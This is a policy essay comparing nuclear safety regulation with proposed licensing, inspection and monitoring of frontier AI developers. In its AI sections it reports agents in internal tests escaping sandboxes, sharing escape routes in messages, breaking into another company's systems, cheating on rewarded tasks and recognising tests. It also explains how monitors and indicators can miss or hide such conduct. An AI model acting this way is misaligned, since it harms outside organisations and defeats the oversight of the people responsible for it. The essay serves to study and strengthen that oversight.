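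The Taskforce also argued that ALARP had become a ratchet. Its clearest example is ONR's objective for the radiation dose that a site gives a member of the public in normal operation. ONR starts from a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which British policy treats as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert of dose adds 5 percent to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. The objective is therefore

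0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts,

or 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

In principle, the objective only tells inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton replies that ONR also describes it as reflecting modern standards, so companies treat it as a target. The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, acquired expensive air filters that the Taskforce says brought a benefit of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this refers to the public limit of 1 millisievert, the standard model puts the benefit at

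0.0000001 sieverts × 0.05 = 0.000000005,

or one in 200 million per year for the person concerned.

The case for relaxing this objective is strong, but it does not justify relaxing ONR's demands on protection against accidents, where the harm could be enormous and the probabilities are much less certain. The Taskforce's case studies are also hard to check because the Taskforce did not cite the evidence behind them, partly to let people speak openly.

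Its remedies included having the government define which nuclear risks are tolerable. ONR would then treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless it had strong reasons not to. A new Commission for Nuclear Regulation would settle major disputes between regulators, while ONR would keep day-to-day control of existing plants.

The Taskforce also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It noted that courts had been inconsistent and that Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, had called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, the £20 million modification might no longer be compulsory even at a plant with a high existing risk. The Taskforce still wanted the decision to take the level of risk into account, so the effect would depend on the wording.

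### The government's response and the replies

In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) set out a plan to implement the recommendations by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable. The government kept the legal dose limits and the standard model of radiation risk. It asked an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June. It was more cautious than the Taskforce on gross disproportion, promising to define the term in law and to consult first on keeping the same level of protection.

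The government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further goals for economic growth, climate and national security. A reasonable argument for this is that if a nuclear plant never opens, a gas plant may keep running and harm people's health. But Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar dual role. An ONR inspector who has to consider growth may find it harder to keep a reactor shut for two years over cracked graphite.

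ONR largely accepted the criticism. After the Taskforce's interim report, it acknowledged "some regulatory challenges" (World Nuclear News, *Taskforce calls for reforms to UK nuclear regulation*). Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, later welcomed the government's plan while promising to uphold safety and security (Business News Wales, *Plan to Overhaul Nuclear System 'Will Speed up Building'*). Policy Exchange, a think tank, was also supportive in its *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025). Conservation groups such as the Wildlife Trusts objected, mainly to proposals on protected habitats that have little to do with the site licence.

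Some changes have begun. ONR has become the default lead regulator for major projects involving several agencies, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). It has also published a policy emphasizing that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement.

Progress on the rest has been slow. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, another think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September. The government's clarification of risk definitions was among the items more than 90 days late. ONR's revised guidance for inspectors is due in December 2026 and is supposed to follow those definitions, so ONR may have to delay the guidance or revise it again after publication.

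## What indicators, findings and inspections would look like at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Where a nuclear plant has pumps to test, a developer has records of what its models do as agents, which run code, open files and use other tools until they finish a task. Developers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent can reach. They may also use a monitor, a second program that reads the record of the agent's work and alerts staff to problems.

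In July 2026 these controls failed at OpenAI. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Without being instructed to, the agents then broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

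### Three candidate indicators

A run here means one agent's work on one task. The three indicators below would cover runs in training, testing and internal use as well as runs for customers.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions per million runs | Runs in which a reviewer confirmed that an agent did something its written permissions did not allow | All tool-using runs, in millions |
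| Share of runs monitored | Runs whose full record a monitor read within an hour, with a way to alert someone who could stop the agent | All tool-using runs |
| Average time to containment | Total hours from the first unauthorized action until the agents lost the access they had gained | Incidents contained in the quarter |

Suppose a developer has 20 million tool-using runs in a quarter and reviewers confirm unauthorized actions in 40 of them. The first indicator is then 2 per million runs. But reviewers can confirm only the violations that someone notices. If the monitors catch a fifth of all violations, the true number is 200. The next quarter, the developer cuts the true number to 100 and improves its monitors so that they catch four-fifths. With the same number of runs, reviewers now confirm 80, and the indicator doubles to 4 per million even though violations fell by half.

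Reviewing a random sample of runs would avoid this problem, but the sample would have to be enormous. If reviewers read 3,000 runs and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1,000 per million, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate above one per million, they would have to read about 3 million runs. No human team could do that every quarter, so the developer would have to rely on its monitors again.

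A developer could also lower the rate by giving its agents wider permissions or by splitting each long task into ten short runs. An agent that opens a forbidden file would raise the rate as much as one that breaks into another company's systems.

The share of runs monitored is easier to measure, but an average can hide poor coverage of the runs that matter most. Suppose a developer monitors all of its 18 million customer runs and half of its 2 million internal runs. It monitors 95 percent of runs overall, but only 50 percent of internal runs. A regulator would want the internal figure reported separately, because OpenAI's incident happened in internal tests, which the company ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The total number of runs should come from the developer's computing records, because a list kept by the monitoring system would leave out any runs the system missed.

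A monitor can also read everything and still miss violations. The developer could test for this by planting known violations and reporting how many the monitor catches, much as nuclear plants report their drill scores. The developer would then have a reason to tune the monitor to the planted violations, so someone else should choose them.

Time to containment depends heavily on when the clock starts. OpenAI's own dates for the July incident allow at least four answers.

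| Clock starts | Days until OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 |
|---|---|
| First unauthorized message between agents, May 12 | 68 |
| First unauthorized internet access, May 26 | 54 |
| Agents regain internet access after a partial repair, July 8 | 11 |
| Security alert, July 19 | less than 1 |

A company would prefer the last answer. It measures how fast staff respond to an alarm, which is worth knowing, but doesn't show how long the agents went unnoticed. Averages and medians can also hide the longest case. If a developer contains 99 small incidents in an hour each and takes 68 days to contain another, the average is about 17 hours and the median is one hour. A regulator would do better to ask for detection time and response time separately, along with the longest case. Even then, a developer that searches its old records and finds a forgotten incident will look worse than one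 that never searched.

A regulator could not yet set sound color thresholds for any of these indicators. The NRC set most of its White thresholds from several years of data on about a hundred reactors. There are only a few frontier developers, and they have no common definitions. A regulator could begin with a trial period that tracks how each company's figures change. I would start with the share of runs monitored, because the easiest way to raise it is to monitor more runs, and it does not penalize a company for finding problems.

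### Capability thresholds

An NRC analyst who assigns a color to a broken diesel generator uses a risk model that the agency and the plant operator both broadly accept, even when they dispute the inputs. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the company promises stronger safeguards or closer study once a model can do it.

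One of the markers used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. In a public document from August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the document, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

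METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and held that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

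Better data might not have settled the matter. METR also used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability to estimate how much faster the company's scores had risen since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of two is well inside both ranges, so either side could defend its answer.

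This resembles a licensee's argument over whether a fault added 9 or 11 in a million to the chance of core damage. But the NRC's number is at least an estimate of danger. A capability threshold is based on what a model could do if nothing stopped it. It leaves out who can use the model and how well the company confines it, although the same model is much more dangerous when poorly confined.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

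A risk model for agents could look like the one for the diesels. Suppose that an agent tries to leave its sandbox once in 100,000 runs, the sandbox fails one time in 20, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. In a quarter with 20 million runs, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is

20,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.

The multiplication assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. At OpenAI, agents left messages telling other agents how to get out. If one agent finds a way out at the start of the quarter and passes it on, nearly all 200 attempts could succeed, which would raise the expected number of unnoticed escapes to 20. The inputs would also change with every new model, so a developer could never collect the decades of failure data that engineers have for pumps.

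Researchers have been trying to adapt the method anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a framework for tracing how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. The main obstacles it lists include that AI systems adapt to new settings and are hard to interpret. The framework sorts hazards by aspects of the system, such as its capabilities and access, and combines the estimates in a risk report card. This would help a developer notice a hazard it had overlooked, even if the numbers were rough.

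*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop on the subject, is more skeptical. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance. The paper argues that, without major changes, the method is a poor fit for language models, partly because they can fail in ways that hide the error.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that the nuclear industry combines probabilistic analysis with deterministic analysis, in which engineers check that a plant can withstand each of a limited set of accidents, however unlikely. The NRC also rates security findings by rules. For now, rules are probably a better fit than probabilistic analysis for an AI agent that keeps looking for a way around a control, because it is more like an attacker than a worn pump.

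The scale below is an invented example of what such rules might look like. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Color | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Green | Broke a rule but stayed inside its sandbox |
| White | Left the sandbox or reached the internet without permission, and lost that access within a day |
| Yellow | Kept that access for more than a day, or gained administrator control of one of the developer's systems |
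| Red | Entered another organization's systems without permission, or copied a model's weights to a place outside the developer's control |

The worst applicable condition would set the color. Staff could usually determine the color from their logs in a few days, without estimating probabilities.

The scale is crude, though. It rates an agent Red for reading one harmless file on an outsider's server, but Green for trying to steal weights and failing at the last barrier. The NRC's new "actual impact" test has the same weakness. Raising the color when only one barrier was left would partly fix it. The scale also covers only what agents do on their own, so a regulator would still need capability thresholds for the danger that a model helps a customer build a weapon.

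### Tests that models outgrow or recognize

Capability thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to measure them, and a test stops being informative once models can do nearly all of it. If one model solves 98 of 100 tasks and another solves 99, the difference could easily be chance, but the second model might also be far more capable on harder tasks. An indicator that is always Green is uninformative for a similar reason.

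Writing harder tests helps, but it contributed to the July incident at OpenAI. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get the answer. A test designed to stay hard may therefore need to let agents stop without penalty.

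Test format also matters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such a test reveals little about what an agent will do after working on its own for hours.

A model may also behave better because a test looks artificial. The Greek outlet LiFO reported in *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested in about 13 percent of automated test scenarios. That figure counts only visible signs, so the true share could have been higher. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 13 percent of tests, the measured rate is 0.87 percent, which is close enough to the rate in real use. If it recognizes 90 percent, the measured rate is 0.1 percent,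 a tenth of the rate in real use.

A nuclear plant can keep an inspector's arrival quiet, but hiding a test from a model is much harder because the model may notice small differences from ordinary work. Records of real use are therefore better evidence of how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff found new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. An outside inspector would need to see those internal records, because testing only the finished product would not reveal them.

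### From outside testers to embedded evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessment mainly as testing models to check or add to the company's own safety evidence. The pledges made in September 2026 were more ambitious. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

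The hard part was deciding what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

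On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on November 16 by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms and argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

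| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Same as regular plant employees | Close to that of an employee, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, records and researchers, depending on the project |
| Publication | The NRC publishes most inspection reports | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
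| If the company ignores a finding | The NRC can issue an order | METR can say so publicly | They may be able to say so publicly |

METR's position at Anthropic is fairly close to a resident inspector's, except in legal power. It can report on the company's models, practices and incidents. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on risk. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike METR, a bank examiner answers to a regulator that the bank did not choose.

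OpenAI's arrangement is closer to a set of short specialist inspections. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest training run of its kind. These subjects are sensible, but thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and that kind of check is most of what a resident inspector does.

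### Pay, independence and redactions

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, although developers give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so displeasing a developer probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But it still needs access, which the developer controls.

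Accenture, a consulting firm, is in a weaker position. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Industry money is not a problem in itself. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on licensees, but they cannot pick their inspectors or stop paying after a bad report.

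METR published its first long study of Anthropic on November 5. The work began before the September pledge and is separate from it, but it gives an idea of what close access can achieve. By Bot Mutiny's account, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. At 40 hours a week, that comes to

2.5 × 40 × 11 = 1,100 hours,

close to what the NRC's reduced baseline program now requires at a nuclear plant in a year. METR spent it all on one question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

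METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

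He may well be right, but his argument is only about publication. The NRC withholds the security indicators from the public while its own staff see every number. If a public authority received METR's full report in confidence, someone with the power to act could check the reasoning without helping Anthropic's competitors. The authority would have to protect the material well. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

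Conversations with staff raise another difficulty. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work. A comparable arrangement at a nuclear plant would require a resident inspector to interview a frightened mechanic in front of his manager and then ask the plant to confirm what the mechanic said.

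Three former OpenAI safety researchers have objected that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make employees who heard about them careful about what they tell an evaluator, a risk the NRC would recognize as that of a chilled work environment.

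### The Hugging Face incident as a finding

Applying the NRC's steps to the July incident shows how these pieces would fit together. The example is hypothetical, since OpenAI has no license for its models and the colors come from the invented scale above.

| Step | What is on record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company fail to meet a standard? | OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training runs where both occurred | A binding requirement on how to isolate internal models |
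| Could it have foreseen and corrected the cause? | An internal team saw signs of both problems in late May | An independent account of what staff knew in May and June |
| How serious was it? | Agents entered another company's systems and obtained limited private data | An agreed scale, and an estimate of how much worse it could have been |
| What response should follow? | OpenAI chose and announced its own measures | A response set in advance, and someone outside the company to approve a restart |

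The most basic gap is the lack of a standard. An NRC inspector could use the licensee's own procedures instead, but the risk assessment process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and only in some cases those it uses internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the incident.

A reviewer would also have to decide which failure to write up. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and the isolation was too weak to contain them. The training failure would be hard to call a performance deficiency because there is no accepted standard for a training run.

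The decision to restart the tests is a narrower candidate for a finding. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. Staff repaired it, blocked some of the agents' access and resumed testing. The people in charge did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, and by July 8 the agents had found another way out. At a nuclear plant, a report filed in the corrective action program in May would have been available to whoever investigated the July outage. The NRC would probably assign such a finding to the cross-cutting area of problem identification and resolution.

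The evidence that the incident was foreseeable seems strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. But nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The company asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident but limited them to July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the observation in late May and the alert on July 19, which an NRC team would have examined first.

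The finding is Red under the invented scale because the agents entered other organizations' systems. They broke into Hugging Face and took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company. If every outside organization had kept them out, the same decision by OpenAI would have been Yellow. The color therefore depends partly on other organizations' security, which is a flaw in the scale. A scale based only on harm done might give White, since the agents obtained limited data and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. Nobody can calculate which color is right, because there is no accepted estimate of how often such an intrusion would cause serious damage.

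A Red finding would put a nuclear plant in Column 4 of the Action Matrix. OpenAI acted faster than the NRC usually does. It quarantined the model and delayed its most advanced training runs, and it published a technical report 38 days after the alert. The NRC allows itself 255 days just to decide a finding's color. An AI regulator could not take that long, because by then the developer might have replaced the model.

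But OpenAI also decided for itself when its agents could resume work. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over the company's restructuring, lists the speed of the restart after a partial fix among the safety decisions that OpenAI's nonprofit should have to answer for. In early July, a short version of the NRC's Chapter 0350 restart checklist might have been enough. OpenAI would have had to find out how the agents reached the internet, ask every team whether it had seen anything similar, and plant a few violations to confirm that the monitors would catch the next attempt.

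## License plus oversight compared with approval alone and supervision alone

Drug regulation and bank regulation both combine approval with supervision. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but the agency also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can withdraw the approval. A bank needs a charter before it opens and permission for most mergers, but not for each loan. Examiners supervise it for as long as it stays open.

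American bank examiners rate banks under a system called CAMELS. They grade a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and then give the bank an overall grade on the same scale. A poor grade can bring more frequent examinations, higher deposit insurance premiums and limits on expansion. The grades are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. CAMELS is closer to the NRC's old SALP scores than to the Action Matrix, since it relies heavily on judgment and no public table sets out how regulators respond to each grade.

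The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the weakness of this approach. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had seen much of what was wrong but had not made the bank fix it in time.

### Five tests

| Test | Approval alone | Supervision alone | License plus oversight |
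|---|---|---|---|
| Models that change after release | Weak, unless major changes need a new approval | Strong, if supervisors follow the company's work | Strong, if the license defines which changes need permission |
| Use inside the company before release | Usually outside the regulator's reach | Visible to supervisors | Visible, and the license can limit it |
| Power to stop an activity | Strong before approval, weak afterward | Depends on the regulator's power to issue orders and willingness to use it | Strong, and some stops can be automatic |
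| Cost and barriers to entry | High before the first sale | Lower at first, but continuing | Highest overall |
| Dependence on the regulator | It must judge well at one moment | It must be skilled and firm all the time | It needs both, but can point to written conditions |

Approval alone works worst for models used internally. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, which a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered. Bills written after an incident can leave the same gap. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes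 incidents during structured testing.

The bill also shows why the power to stop a company is more useful than the power to fine it. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it stop. Under a license, it would also risk losing its right to operate.

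Compliance costs matter most for smaller companies. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent at one with $500 million. Most proposals therefore exempt small developers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, exempts them automatically because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

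The last test is the hardest to settle through regulatory design. Written conditions help a timid inspector, who can point to a broken condition instead of arguing that a model is dangerous. But they don't guarantee that anyone will check for compliance. The NRC's 2026 inspection cuts greatly reduced oversight of reactors while leaving every reactor license in force.

### One upgrade under three regimes

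Suppose a developer has a model that thousands of companies use to write software. Its original training took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. In March, staff train it further by having it practice long tasks and rewarding success. This takes 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or 4 percent of the original amount. The upgraded model can work unattended for a day instead of two hours and is much better at finding security flaws in software. Staff start using it in their own research at once and plan to release it in six weeks.

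Under approval alone, the developer first asks whether the upgrade needs approval. It doesn't if the law covers only training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Tech Policy Press objects to compute thresholds because later training can change what a model can do without crossing them. Caputo (2025) argues more broadly that such rules weaken as developers make more of their progress through means other than initial training.

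Lawmakers could instead require approval for any upgrade that improves a model by more than 20 percent on an agreed test. The developer could then make five upgrades of 15 percent each:

1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.01.

The model would be twice as good, and no single step would have needed approval. Comparing each upgrade with the last approved version would close this loophole. But the developer's staff could still use the model internally while the application was pending, and the regulator would have no regular way to learn how customers' agents behaved after approval.

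Under supervision alone, officials hear about the upgrade in March. They read the test results and notice that the developer designed its monitors for two-hour tasks, so an agent that works all day might do something harmful in small steps that each look harmless. They ask the developer to wait, but it replies that its monitors are good enough. The officials then have to prove otherwise before the planned release, mostly with the developer's own data, or the model goes out on schedule.

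With a license, the developer has already agreed to a safety case for the original model. It also has to answer a few questions about each change, much as a reactor licensee does under 10 CFR 50.59:

1. Can the new version do something dangerous that the safety case assumed it could not do?
2. Could it get around a safeguard that the safety case relies on?
3. Will it have wider access to other systems?
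4. Has the developer changed its method of testing for danger?

If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, the developer needs an amendment before it releases the model or lets staff use it widely. Until then, it can keep studying the model in isolation. For this upgrade, the answer to the first question is yes, and the answer to the second is probably yes. For a correction to the way the model writes dates, all four answers are no, so the developer records the change and proceeds without an amendment.

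This sorting keeps the work manageable. Suppose that four developers each make 50 changes a year and that a review takes five specialists 30 working days. If one change in ten needs an amendment, the regulator spends

20 × 5 × 30 = 3,000 working days a year,

which is about 14 full-time specialists at 220 days each. Reviewing all 200 changes would take about 136.

The estimate of one in ten may be optimistic. Developers upgrade models to make them more capable, so the first question could catch nearly every important upgrade, and the regulator would end up approving each model. A developer could avoid some of this by building safeguards for a more capable model than it has now. The regulator would then approve a range of capabilities, and upgrades within that range could go ahead without new approval. The developer would still judge its own changes first, so inspectors would need to check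 a sample of the changes for which it answered no.

### What the law requires now

No American law requires a developer to hold a license before training or releasing a frontier model, but several governments have adopted other parts of the system.

| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | What developers must or may do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
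| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | None specified; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | None specified; fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2, 2026 | May give the government early access to a model | None; the order disclaims mandatory licensing |
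| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Promise internal controls and outside audits | None; not legally enforceable |

The EU has the strongest stopping power in the table, but companies don't need its approval before releasing a model. Its rules mainly cover models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them. California goes a little further on internal use, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that incident reporting is common across these regimes, though the deadlines differ.

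Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. That claim is too strong for the EU, where companies have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks, but it is a fair criticism of California, which mostly holds a company to a framework the company wrote. The NRC also holds licensees to their own procedures, but only alongside requirements that licensees cannot rewrite.

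The White House accord has the structure of an oversight system but no one to enforce it. Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or test method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations.

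Congress may expand AI oversight. A Senate draft would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican still holds the White House (2026 forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

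### A voluntary pause and a government order

The events of 2026 make it possible to compare a company's decision to stop with a government's order.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the reward-based training in the upgrade example, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20 an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

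In June, the government had compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered it on June 12 to deny access to foreign nationals and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. Commerce allowed limited access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

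| | OpenAI's August pause | Commerce's June order |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some training of the newest models | Public access to two models |
| Who chose the scope | OpenAI | Commerce |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 18 days |
| Who decided when to restart | OpenAI | Commerce |

OpenAI's pause covered training, which the June order did not, and the company knew its own systems far better than an official could. But it decided for itself whether the danger was over, and its competitors could keep training. That gives a company a reason to restart early even if its managers are sincere. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on outside control of AI developers, describes the same problem in oversight by contract, because a company can withdraw when the stakes are highest. It argues that contracts are a start but that lasting oversight will need licensing,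 compulsory reporting and sanctions.

The Commerce order was binding, but its legal basis was weak. The department imposed it through a confidential letter requiring a license for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from particular countries, yet covered nearly all foreign nationals. The piece also questions whether answering a user's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees its weights or code. A legal technology company with Canadian staff sued over the order on June 23.

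An NRC order, by contrast, has a firm basis in law, and the licensee can ask for a hearing. A license for an AI developer could offer the same protection. It could also set automatic stops, like the shutdown deadlines in a reactor's technical specifications. It could, for example, require the company to stop its agents within an hour if their monitoring system failed, and to restart them only after someone had tested the monitoring system. The company and its competitors would know the rule in advance.

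### The case for licensing

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of the time, but could become justified if models posed a large enough risk to the public and other rules appeared inadequate. A developer might need a license to develop a model, to release it widely, or both. The paper included development partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

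Later proposals put more weight on control before a system is developed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would bar developers from training potentially risky frontier systems unless they submit to oversight, and suggests making access to the latest chips depend on participation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that developers should make their case for safety before development begins. It uses the NRC as one model of "approval regulation", though the NRC exercises much of its control after issuing a license.

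The main advantage of a license is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. To get permission, the company must explain its safeguards and let inspectors in, and the regulator can withhold permission without first proving that harm is likely. This matters when the company has nearly all the evidence.

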